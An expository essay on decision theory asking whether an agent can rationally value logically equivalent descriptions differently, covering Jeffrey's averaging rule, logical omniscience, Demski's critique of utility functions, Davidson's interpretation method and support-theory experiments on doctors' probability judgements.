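# Preferences over Sentences: What It Costs to Value Logically Equivalent Descriptions Differently

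## Worlds, propositions and sentences as objects of preference

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose given what it believes and wants. In the standard theories, preferences rank ways the world could turn out. The alternative is to let preferences rank sentences, so that two descriptions of the same outcome can have different values.

Suppose a hospital operates on a hundred people with lung cancer. "Ninety of the hundred will live" and "ten of the hundred will die" describe the same result. The pair goes back to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy and described the outcomes in terms of either survival or deaths. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses it as a first example of a framing effect, in which people choose differently because the same options are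 described differently. Most readers will probably find the first sentence more welcome. Can an agent rationally give two sentences different values when logic guarantees that they are true or false together?

Sentences with that guarantee are *logically equivalent*. The hospital pair is not quite logically equivalent, because we need the added premise that a patient who does not live dies. If we replace "will die" with "will not live" and read both numbers as exact, the two sentences are equivalent by logic alone.

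### Sets of worlds

A *possible world* is a way things could be that settles every question of fact. Working models use something smaller. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026), a world is a complete outcome state relevant to the problem at hand. A *proposition* is what a sentence expresses, and the standard treatment identifies it with the set of worlds where the sentence is true. For a group of 100 people, "ninety will live" and "ten will not live" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition and there is only one thing to value.

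Logical words then become operations on sets. In Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), "A or B" is the union of A and B, "A and B" is their intersection, and "not A" contains every world outside A. Every sentence that cannot be false corresponds to the set of all worlds, so there is only one tautology. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) relies on this point. (The "invariance" in that title is an unrelated condition, about whether desirability changes with probability.) "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy" and Fermat's Last Theorem therefore express the same proposition, which is hard to believe, since the first is trivial and the second took centuries to prove.

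The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) lays out a three-step scale that philosophers use to sort expressions by what a speaker can swap inside them without changing the truth of the whole.

- "It is not the case that" is *extensional*. Only the truth value of the sentence after it matters, so any true sentence can replace any other.
- "Necessarily" is *intensional*. "Snow is white" and "two plus two is four" are both true, but only the second is necessarily true. The safe swaps are between sentences true in the same worlds.
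- "Sees that" is *hyperintensional*, meaning that even those swaps can fail. Someone who watches Mary with an ice cream sees that she is eating it, but does not thereby see that she is eating it and that John either is or is not having chips. The two clauses are logically equivalent, yet John may be nowhere in sight.

Cresswell coined "hyperintensional" in 1975 for failures of substitution between logical equivalents. The term now also covers such failures between sentences that are true in the same worlds for any other reason, including some cases that are easy to explain. Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, asks whether "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" express the same proposition, given that Orwell was Blair. A rational person can clearly be sure of one and doubt the other, because logic alone can't tell them that the two names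 refer to the same man. "John likes Mary" and "Mary is liked by John" are a better test because they are logically equivalent. Mahtani is more cautious about such cases, saying that people, "arguably even rational people", can have different credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) in logically equivalent sentences and different preferences over them.

On this scale, standard decision theory makes preference intensional. It allows two true sentences to differ in value, but not two sentences that are true in the same worlds. The dispute is over whether a rational preference could be hyperintensional. Some logicians already think that at least one related practical attitude, intention, can be. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) make the familiar point that if intending something meant intending everything it entails, there would be no difference between an agent's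 aims and their side effects. They then argue that intending something should not even imply intending what is logically equivalent to it. Their argument does not automatically extend to preference.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Two frameworks dominate the theory of choice under uncertainty. The first, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, has *states*, which are features of the world outside the agent's control, and *outcomes*, which are the good or bad things that happen to the agent. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with the example of a walk.

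| Act | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | a very pleasant walk | a soaking |
| Carry the umbrella | a fairly pleasant walk | a fairly pleasant walk |

The value of an act f is its expected utility, the sum over all states s of the probability of s times the utility of the outcome that f yields in s:

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and the utilities are 10 for the very pleasant walk, 8 for the fairly pleasant one and 0 for the soaking. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8.

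Richard Jeffrey's framework, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), attaches both credence and *desirability*, a measure of how good it would be for something to be true, to propositions. Acts are the propositions the agent can make true. This has some appeal for AI theorists. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because "I will pick up the pen" belongs to the same collection of propositions as "it rains". Savage's theory, unlike Jeffrey's, also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one that delivers a soaking from the rain in dry weather.

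The centre of Jeffrey's theory is the *averaging rule*. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, with credences that are not both zero. Then

des(A or B) = (P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by their credences, so it never falls outside the range of the two. Someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum should rank "one or the other" between them.

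Broome's example is a swim with friends, which may or may not bring on cramp. Here it is with numbers made up for the purpose. Say the agent has credence 0.05 that it will swim and get cramp, with desirability −20, and credence 0.45 that it will swim without cramp, with desirability 10. Then

des(swim) = (0.05 × (−20) + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 3.5 / 0.5 = 7

The −20 is itself an average, because an agent with cramp might drown or survive. If the chance of drowning given cramp is 1 in 100, drowning has desirability −1,010, and surviving the cramp has desirability −10, the average is −10.1 − 9.9 = −20. In the axiomatic version of the theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out, every proposition breaks down into more specific ones in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of credence.

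### Why equivalent sentences come out equal

The requirement that logically equivalent descriptions receive the same value is called *invariance*, or sometimes *extensionality*. Oddly, neither theory has it as an axiom. Bolker proved a representation theorem, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising a quantity, in this case desirability. His axioms, none of which concerns sentences, require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, a qualitative form of the averaging rule, and a further condition that lets one test whether two propositions are equally probable.

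Invariance enters at an earlier stage, with the choice of objects. One can build the objects of Jeffrey's theory from a language by grouping all its sentences into classes of logical equivalents. Each class is a single object, and "and", "or" and "not" operate on classes. Only then does one assign each class a credence and a desirability, except that the class of contradictions has no desirability. Since a sentence has a value only through its class, logically equivalent sentences cannot differ in value.

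Savage's theory reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, so two descriptions that assign the same outcome to every state describe the same act. However, the mathematics allows any set to serve as the outcomes, so a modeller could enter "ninety live" and "ten die" as separate outcomes with different utilities. Savage rules this out by interpreting outcomes as things that happen to people, but the mathematics doesn't require that interpretation.

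So a critic of invariance cannot just drop an axiom, but has to change what the numbers are assigned to. The change affects even the use of the averaging rule. To apply that rule in the swimming example, the calculation had to replace "I swim" with "I swim and get cramp, or I swim and do not get cramp". These are different sentences but the same proposition, so Jeffrey's theory allows the replacement automatically. Without invariance, the critic would have to justify it separately.

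Preference logic, a branch of modal logic, offers a possible middle course. It starts with a ranking of worlds and "lifts" it to a ranking of propositions by a rule, such as comparing the best worlds in each set or comparing the worst. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* treats the survival and death framings as a change in the lifting rule, not in the ranking of worlds, and includes a proof that changes in the rule do not reduce to changes in the ranking. This is an attractive account of what people do, but it does not make the two sentences different objects of preference. Under any single rule, a set of worlds has only one place in the ranking of propositions, and the preference reverses only because the wording has changed the rule.

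### Logical omniscience

A theorist can sort sentences into classes on paper and leave it there. An agent whose attitudes are to respect the classes has to know which sentences belong together, and the sets-of-worlds picture credits it with that knowledge automatically. On the account that has been standard since the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, an agent knows A when A is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Belief works the same way. Three conditions follow, and together they make up *logical omniscience*:

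- If the agent knows A, and A entails B, then the agent knows B.
- If A is a logical truth, the agent knows A.
- The agent never knows both A and not-A.

If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so if A holds throughout the compatible worlds, B does too. Logical truths hold in all worlds, and therefore in the compatible ones. No world makes both A and not-A true. Economists often use a different model, due to Robert Aumann, which divides the states into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart, but *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* classes it as equivalent and subject to the same difficulty. Similar constraints apply to credences. A logical truth gets credence 1, a contradiction gets 0, and B gets at least as much credence as anything that entails it. Equivalent sentences entail each other, so they get equal credence.

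A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it already knows, but it may not know whether it is raining or who won the election. Every possible world may be compatible with its knowledge, whereas only one would be compatible with complete factual knowledge. Savage himself saw that logical omniscience is an awkward requirement. A person who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, calls the problem "entirely general", since it concerns logical consequence as much as arithmetic.

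The conditions describe real thinkers badly. Mathematicians worked with Peano's axioms of arithmetic for more than a century without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from them. One way to save the conditions is to interpret them as requiring only that an agent be *committed* to the consequences of its beliefs, whether or not it has drawn them. This is more plausible, but it concerns what the agent ought to believe rather than what it does believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality also questions why a finite agent should be committed to believing infinitely many sentences, or why someone with one inconsistency among their beliefs should be committed to everything.

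### Unnoticed and noticed equivalence

An agent can value two equivalent sentences differently for two quite different reasons, and most confusion about invariance comes from running them together.

An agent may value two equivalent sentences differently because it hasn't noticed that they are equivalent. Mahtani's example is someone who is very confident that John likes Mary but unsure of a convoluted equivalent claim. *Constructive Decision Theory* represents such an agent formally. Its options are pieces of text, similar to small programs that contain tests, and the agent has a *theory*, a set of statements it takes as axioms. Any interpretation of the tests must make those axioms true in every state. If the axioms make "ninety live" and "ten die" equivalent, the two must pick out the same states. Otherwise they may pick out different states, and an agent that values them differently is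 consistent with its own axioms. It has still missed the equivalence, which a proof would correct.

The agent may instead have noticed that the two hospital sentences are equivalent and not care. It agrees that no possible course of events makes one true and the other false, but still gives the first a higher value. A proof of equivalence would not help, because the agent already has one. Either it is making some other kind of mistake, or it values the description itself.

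There is plenty of evidence that people fail to notice when sentences are logically equivalent; theorems often surprise them, for example. It is harder to show that someone who has noticed the equivalence still values the sentences differently. A framing experiment in which each person sees only one wording does not show this, because the participants have had no chance to compare the two. The obvious test is to show the agent both sentences with a proof that they are equivalent, then ask about its preferences again.

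The two cases also differ in the agent's credences. An agent that has missed an equivalence may mistakenly assign the two sentences different credences as well as different desirabilities. Once it has noticed the equivalence, it knows that the sentences must have the same truth value, so its credences in them should agree and any remaining difference is in desirability alone.

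## The case for valuing descriptions instead of whole worlds

In the standard picture, value belongs to worlds, and a sentence gets its value from the worlds in which it is true. But an agent never has a whole world in front of it. It has thoughts such as "the patient will recover" or "I will be late", and it seems odd that it should have to evaluate complete histories of the universe before it can prefer one of these to the other. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, builds an argument on this. Abram Demski is an AI alignment researcher, and he calls the argument orthodox because it stays close to Bayesian expected utility theory. His agents still have credences and still choose whatever they expect to be best. What he gives up is a view he calls *reductive utility*, which makes three claims:

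- A world is a physical configuration of the universe, and beliefs are about these configurations.
- An agent's preferences are a function from worlds to real numbers.
- That function is *computable*, meaning that some program can take a description of a world and work out its utility to any accuracy one asks for.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he can't recall anyone defending all the claims together outside conversation. He wrote the post partly because another alignment researcher had said something close to the third claim.

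### Quarks and beauty

The first claim, which starts from physics, is that there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and that a list of independent statements about it determines everything else, apart from a few extra facts such as where in the universe the agent is. Demski objects that nobody has a viewpoint from which they could see this list. An agent starts from its own experience and infers both tables and quarks from it. A theory of its beliefs should therefore let it have beliefs about tables directly, without translating them into beliefs about quarks.

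The second claim is awkward because a utility function over physical configurations has to identify valuable things from the physical facts alone. Someone who cares about beauty would need a utility function that calculates how much beauty there is from the positions of quarks. The claim also leaves no room for moral uncertainty, because nothing remains to be unsure about once the physical facts are known.

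Demski would rather assign values directly to events such as "the concert is beautiful", as Jeffrey's theory does. These values must obey the averaging rule, but the agent need not calculate them from the values of worlds. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. This is plausible as psychology, though many defenders of utility functions never meant them to describe how people think.

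### The button

The argument against the third claim is mathematical. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day from now to eternity. It gets utility 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does, and it doesn't mind waiting. We can write each world as an infinite string with one digit per day, using 1 if the agent presses the button that day and 0 if it doesn't. The string 0001000... has utility 10, and the string of all zeros has utility −10.

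No program can compute this function, however fast the computer. Suppose a program could, and we ask it for the utility of the endless string of zeros to within 1. It must halt with an answer between −11 and −9, and because it halts, it can have read only finitely many digits, say none beyond the thousandth. If we then give it a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it reads the same digits and prints the same answer, but the right answer is 10. In general, a computable utility function has to be continuous, which means that digits far enough along the string can make only a tiny difference to the result. The button preference is not continuous, because a single digit can change the utility by 20 however far along the string it is.

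The agent can calculate its expected utility without the function. Suppose it starts with credence 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will first press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. (Demski describes an agent of this kind, but these numbers are only illustrative.) After n days without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and its expected utility is 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10.

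| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each row takes one line of arithmetic to calculate, and the agent never has to inspect an infinite string. It compares its current expectation with the 10 it would get by pressing now, so it presses on the first day.

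Demski takes the example from the procrastination paradox, but he does not offer this as a solution to it. The hard part of the paradox is that an agent may be unable to work out, even from its own source code, whether it will ever press the button. If waiting brings some benefit, one of Demski's agents could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it will eventually press it. He counts this as an alignment problem because the people who built such a system might well object.

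Using only two worlds, "I press at some point" and "I never press", doesn't remove the difficulty. A program could then compute the utility in one line, but a world has to settle every question of fact, so it must include the daily record that the agent observes.

A critical review appended to Demski's post contains two better objections. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thinks theorists should understand the computable ones properly before they generalise. The reviewer also shows that the agent's expected utility was easy to calculate only because its credences were easy to calculate. Suppose that coin flips pick a random computer program at the beginning of time, and that the button is pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. The agent can still compute the probability of any finite record of days by running the candidate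 programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant and which no program can compute. The agent's expected utility is 20 times this constant minus 10, so it is uncomputable too.

The reviewer's counterexample seriously weakens this argument. The button example still shows that an agent can have computable expectations when its utility function on worlds is uncomputable. But whether the expectations are computable depends on the agent's credences, and moving from worlds to events does not guarantee it. Demski later said that he had conflated three points: beliefs can attach directly to events, values can too, and uncomputable utilities look less strange to someone who starts from expectations. Only the last point is about computability, so the counterexample does not affect the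 other two.

### Events without worlds

Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory supply what those two points need. They start with a collection of events and the operations "and", "or" and "not". The axioms don't require reading these as operations on sets of worlds, and Demski drops that reading. A world is then an event so specific that it settles every question, and the collection need not contain any.

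Bolker's version excludes whole worlds because it assumes that events are *atomless*, meaning that every possible event, however detailed, splits into more specific ones, as the swim with friends did. Broome keeps the sets of worlds and similarly concludes that no event in the theory consists of a single world. The two presentations differ less than they seem to, because Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that every structure of this kind matches some family of sets. Bolker's events can therefore also be treated as sets of worlds.

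An agent who values events without worlds is not necessarily valuing descriptions. The events form a *Boolean algebra*, so the laws of propositional logic hold among them as identities. "Not not A" is the same event as A, and so is "A and B, or A and not B". "I press the button" and "it is false that I do not press the button" therefore name one event with one desirability, just as in the sets-of-worlds picture.

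A Boolean algebra has to obey propositional logic but not the whole of mathematics, so it can include Fermat's Last Theorem as an ordinary event that might or might not hold. An agent could then value the theorem differently from "if Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy", which it could not do when both were the set of all worlds. But sentences whose equivalence depends only on "and", "or" and "not" are still the same event, however long they are, so the agent must value them equally.

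Values depend on sentences only at the end of Demski's post, where he replaces the utility function with a *logically uncertain variable*, a quantity the agent keeps estimating while still working out what follows from what. The estimates come from logical induction, which assigns credences to sentences. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a set of bets. Until it finds a proof that two sentences are equivalent, it can assign them different credences and expect more utility if one is true than if the other is.

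Demski leaves the technical details open, but this is clearly the kind of difference that comes from failing to notice an equivalence, and a proof should remove it. In the post, Demski does not defend an agent that has the proof and still prefers one wording.

### When the agent's physics changes

The best reason for valuing descriptions comes from scientific progress. Suppose an agent's utility function takes arrangements of Newtonian particles as its input. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, it no longer believes in anything the function can evaluate. Alignment researchers call this an *ontological crisis*. Demski's reviewer agrees that the problem is real, and that it is more natural to define preferences over the high-level things an agent cares about, such as human welfare or paperclips.

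An agent that values sentences can keep them when its theory of the world changes. Suppose a Newtonian agent values "the bells on Earth and the bells on Mars ring at the same moment". After learning relativity, it still has the sentence, the value it gave the sentence and many of the inferences it used to draw from it. But in relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same moment, so the sentence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the observer. The agent could settle on Earth's clocks or Mars's, or decide that it never cared much about exact simultaneity, and its old preference does not determine which. Valuing the sentence has kept the agent's values from becoming undefined as soon as its theory changed, but it still has to work out what those values now refer to.

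The reviewer's main complaint is that no one has specified what language the agent builds its propositions in, or how observations change the desirabilities it gives them. The reviewer thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution until someone specifies both and proves that the resulting agents behave well. Demski seems to expect logical induction to supply what is missing, but he has not shown that it can.

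The reviewer also doesn't think it necessary to abandon utility functions. A rival theory called *infra-Bayesian physicalism* handles changes of ontology while keeping utility functions, though it replaces ordinary expectations with, roughly, worst-case expectations over a set of probability distributions. The reviewer admits that the theory has caveats, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that a utility function must fail whenever the physical theory behind it does. The possibility that our physics will change is a good reason to state values in terms of ordinary concepts, but it doesn't by itself justify valuing two equivalent sentences differently.

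### Davidson's uninterpreted sentences

Davidson (2004) uses Jeffrey's theory to explain how the way an agent uses its sentences could fix what they mean. In an essay first published in 1980 and included in *Problems of Rationality*, he imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter does not know what the speaker believes, wants or means, and seems unable to discover any one of these without the others. Davidson therefore starts with the speaker's preference that one sentence be true rather than another, which an interpreter could in principle detect without knowing any of the three.

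Davidson had a practical reason for this choice. Experimenters who test decision theory describe the options in words, and assume that their subjects understand the words as they do. He says that experimental results have repeatedly challenged this assumption. Harnay and Rème, in *Davidson*, trace his project to experiments at Stanford in the 1950s and to a "wording effect" that undermined the theory.

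The method applies the averaging rule to sentences. Give every tautology a desirability of 0, on the ground that nobody cares whether a tautology is true. Since "s or not s" is a tautology, the rule says that

0 = P(s) · des(s) + P(not s) · des(not s)

The two credences add up to 1, so

P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not s))

If s has desirability 6 and its negation has desirability −4, the speaker's credence in s must be 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The equation also implies that a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a tautology or both be worse than one.

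To use any of this, the interpreter has to know which expression means "not". Davidson looks for the *Sheffer stroke*, written s|t, which means "not both s and t" and from which one can define all the other truth-functional connectives. "s|s" means "not s". "q|(q|q)" is a tautology, because it denies that q and not-q are both true. If an unknown connective is the stroke, then, a speaker who ranks s above q|(q|q) will not rank s|s above it too, and a speaker who ranks s below it will not rank s|s below it too. Davidson argues that no other truth-functional connective passes this test for all sentences, provided that the speaker does not value every sentence of the form s|s equally. (His own formula for the tautology is longer but does the same job.)

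The interpreter then identifies the other connectives by matching values. If the speaker always values "~s" as much as "s|s", the tilde means "not". With the connectives identified, the interpreter can work out the speaker's credences and desirabilities for all sentences and turn to the remaining vocabulary. If the speaker has high credence in a sentence when the coffee is ready and low credence when it isn't, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready.

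All of this requires the speaker to give equivalent sentences the same value. Suppose the speaker gives s a value of 1, s|s a value of −1 and most tautologies a value of 0, but gives one tautology a value of 2 because it is elegant. That tautology ranks above both s and s|s, so the real Sheffer stroke fails the test and the interpreter rejects it. The matching step can fail too. If the speaker prefers the sound of "~s" to that of "s|s", the two sentences will have different values, and the interpreter will not recognise "~" as "not".

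Davidson assumes that logically equivalent sentences are equally desirable. *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* (Rabinowicz 2002) lists this as a constraint that anyone who starts with sentences has to add to Bolker and Jeffrey's.

The constraint is demanding because the letters in the test can stand for sentences of any length, so the speaker has to treat every tautology as a tautology, however well disguised. Davidson expects some failures, and his interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are consistent only up to a point. The interpreter could probably still understand a speaker with a few favourite phrasings, but would have no basis for interpretation if wording routinely changed the values. Davidson's account therefore offers little support to anyone who wants to assign values to sentences. If an agent's preferences are to help fix what its sentences mean after its physics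 changes, they have to follow some pattern, and the pattern he relies on is invariance.

Rabinowicz also finds flaws in the test itself. "Neither s nor t" passes trivially, because on that reading q|(q|q) is a contradiction, contradictions have no place in the ranking, and so the test never applies. Requiring the formula to have a place in the ranking solves this. Connectives that are not truth-functional, such as "it is improbable that both", are harder to exclude. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter could also find out which sentences the speaker holds true, or guess what the connective means and check whether the speaker's other preferences fit that guess.

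A more serious difficulty is that a language has too few sentences to meet the assumptions of Bolker's theorem. Grouping logically equivalent sentences together gives a Boolean algebra, but the theorem assumes that the algebra is both atomless and *complete*, where completeness means that every set of events, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in the algebra. An atomless algebra contains an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, and completeness then requires a different disjunction for every subset of the list. There are uncountably many such subsets, but a language whose sentences are finite strings has only countably many sentences.

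Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start", though he allows that proving an approximate version of the theorem might rescue it. The same problem affects *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which also assumes a complete and atomless algebra. If the agents in that post think in sentences, they have no sentences for most of the events the theorem requires them to rank.

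## What the averaging rule requires of equivalent sentences

Bolker's theorem requires more events than a language has sentences, but an agent can follow Jeffrey's averaging rule without the theorem. The rule also works on written sentences, if "A or B" stands for a string of words rather than a set of worlds. The formula is the same, but it is much less demanding for sentences than for propositions. A set of worlds can be split into two parts in countless ways, and Jeffrey's theory requires the average to be the same for all of them. A written disjunction has only the two disjuncts that appear in it, and the rule does not apply to sentences of any other form.

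The averaging rule alone doesn't force an agent to give logically equivalent sentences the same value, but it does if the agent also accepts two other rules that sound harmless. The proofs of these two claims don't come from a published source, but both are short enough to check by hand.

### Averaging on its own

Take an ordinary Jeffrey agent, whose credences obey logic and who gives equivalent sentences equal values. Then revise its values as follows:

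- Add 1 to the value of every double negation, meaning every sentence of the form "not not A".
- Give every disjunction of exclusive sentences the average of its disjuncts' new values, weighted by credence.
- Leave every other sentence alone.

The instructions are consistent because they never give a sentence two different values. Each sentence has only one main connective, so only one instruction applies to it. The second instruction isn't circular, since a disjunct is always shorter than the disjunction it belongs to. The agent obeys the averaging rule everywhere and still values "not not A" more than A.

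The extra point spreads to other sentences. Suppose A is "it will rain tomorrow", with credence 0.4 and value 6, while "not not A" has value 7 and "not A" has value −4. Then "A or not A" is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0, but "(not not A) or not A", which is also a tautology, is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.4. Savage suggested to Jeffrey that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that, on this reading, a tautology is no news. This agent would be slightly pleased to hear the second tautology, which is peculiar but doesn't violate the averaging rule.

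### Two rules that force equal values

Now suppose the agent also accepts these rules for all sentences A and B:

- *Unpacking*: A has the same value as "(A and B) or (A and not B)".
- *Order*: "A and B" has the same value as "B and A".

Let A and A' be logically equivalent sentences with a credence above zero, and let the agent's credences obey logic. Unpacking A by A' gives

des(A) = des("(A and A') or (A and not A')")

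By the averaging rule, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the values of "A and A'" and "A and not A'". The second of these is impossible, because A and A' are equivalent, so it has zero credence and drops out:

des(A) = des("A and A'")

Unpacking A' by A gives, in the same way,

des(A') = des("A' and A")

The order rule makes the two right-hand sides equal, so des(A) = des(A').

The agent that likes double negations obeys averaging and order, so it must break unpacking somewhere. It does so with "not not A", which unpacks by A into "((not not A) and A) or ((not not A) and not A)". The second half is impossible, and the first is a conjunction, which kept its old value of 6. The unpacked sentence is therefore worth 6, while "not not A" is worth 7.

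The proof fails without the order rule. For example, an agent that likes to hear good news first might add a point to "the soup is good", with a conjunction inheriting the point only from its first conjunct and a disjunction inheriting it from whichever disjunct is true. Unpacking and averaging both still work for this agent, unpacking because both halves of an unpacked sentence begin with the original sentence. But the agent values "the soup is good and the fish is bad" one point more than "the fish is bad and the soup is good".

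The proof also applies when A and A' are not logically equivalent, as long as the agent gives no credence to either being true without the other. For example, someone who is certain that George Orwell was Eric Blair must value "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" equally, even though logic alone does not make the two sentences equivalent.

A critic of invariance can fairly object that the two extra rules are themselves instances of invariance. A and its unpacked form are logically equivalent, so anyone who doubts the general principle may doubt this instance too. The best answer is that the averaging rule is almost useless without unpacking. If the agent in the swimming example rejects unpacking, it can value "I swim" at 50, even though it agrees that it will either get cramp or not and that neither kind of swim is worth more than 10. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*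 builds unpacking into its version of Jeffrey's formula rather than treating it as a separate rule. The formula defines the desirability of A as an average over any exhaustive list of exclusive possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given A.

### Credence in the impossible

The proof assumed that the agent gives no credence to impossible sentences. An agent that isn't logically omniscient may give them some without realising it. Consider a concert organiser who is thinking about two guarantees:

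- A: every guest who has paid has a seat.
- A': no guest without a seat has paid.

These are logically equivalent, but suppose the organiser hasn't noticed and has the following attitudes (the numbers are only illustrative).

| Sentence | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and A' | 0.45 | 8 |
| A and not A' | 0.05 | 48 |
| A' and not A | 0 | not needed |
| Neither A nor A' | 0.5 | not needed |

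The second row describes a concert where everyone who has paid has a seat, and where someone without a seat has also paid. The organiser likes the idea because it brings in extra money without any angry customers. Unpacking and averaging then give

des(A) = (0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × 48) / 0.5 = (3.6 + 2.4) / 0.5 = 12

des(A') = (0.45 × 8) / 0.45 = 8

Suppose the organiser can either put on the concert with the guarantee or rent out the hall, and renting it out is worth 10. The organiser puts on the concert if the contract uses the first wording but rents out the hall if it uses the second. Someone who knows that the two guarantees are equivalent might be able to make money from the difference by trading with the organiser.

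The organiser hasn't broken any of the three rules. A Jeffrey agent could have exactly these attitudes to two unrelated sentences, for which all four rows would be possible. The only mistake is to give credence to a row that logic excludes. (Some representation theorems cover agents who make mistakes of this kind.)

The gap in value depends on the organiser's credence in the impossible row and how good that row seems. The row has a tenth of the credence in A and is worth 40 more than the row above it, so it adds 4 to the value of A. If the organiser begins to suspect the equivalence and lowers the impossible row's credence from 0.05 to 0.01, leaving the first row unchanged, A is worth about 8.9. The organiser then rents out the hall under either wording. With a full proof, the impossible row's credence falls to zero and both guarantees are worth 8.

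Someone who checks only the credences in A and A', which are 0.5 and 0.45 here, could easily overlook this mistake. If the organiser also gave a credence of 0.05 to "A' and not A", with a value of 8, A and A' would both have a credence of 0.5 but would still be worth 12 and 8. To find the mistake, one has to ask about combinations such as "A' and not A".

Under these rules, any difference in value between equivalent sentences comes from credence in something impossible. If an agent has noticed the equivalence, gives no credence to either impossible combination and still prefers one wording, it must reject averaging, unpacking or order. Existing theories of description-dependent judgement mostly reject unpacking, but for credences rather than directly for values.

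### Support theory

Psychologists have good evidence that people's credences violate unpacking. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) defines one kind of *unpacking effect*, in the same form used above, as people giving noticeably different probabilities to A and to "(A and B) or (A and not B)".

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested a version of this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities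 should add up to 100%.

"None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as the last four entries on the long list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while doctors with the long list gave the four entries a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

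Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge the probability of descriptions, which they call *hypotheses*, and not of events. Each hypothesis A has a *support* s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares A with an alternative B, and exactly one of them is true, the judged probability of A is

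P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use the example of homicide, which the killer commits either as an acquaintance of the victim or as a stranger. The theory in its later form says that

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

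So the longer description usually seems more probable. It may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, cite an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich in which people judged whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers depended on whether the experimenters had led them to think of the other days as a group or one by one, even though presumably nobody had forgotten the other days.

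Support theory's formula keeps one law of probability, that when there are only two hypotheses, their probabilities add up to 1. Redelmeier and colleagues checked this with 149 medical students, who read about a man in hospital with a heart attack. On average, half the students put his chance of surviving the stay at 78%, and the other half put his chance of dying during it at 21%.

The law fails with more than two hypotheses. When 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about the same patient, each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern within individuals, which suggests that it doesn't come from averaging over different people. They told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain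 course, then asked how likely each major was. Only seven gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less.

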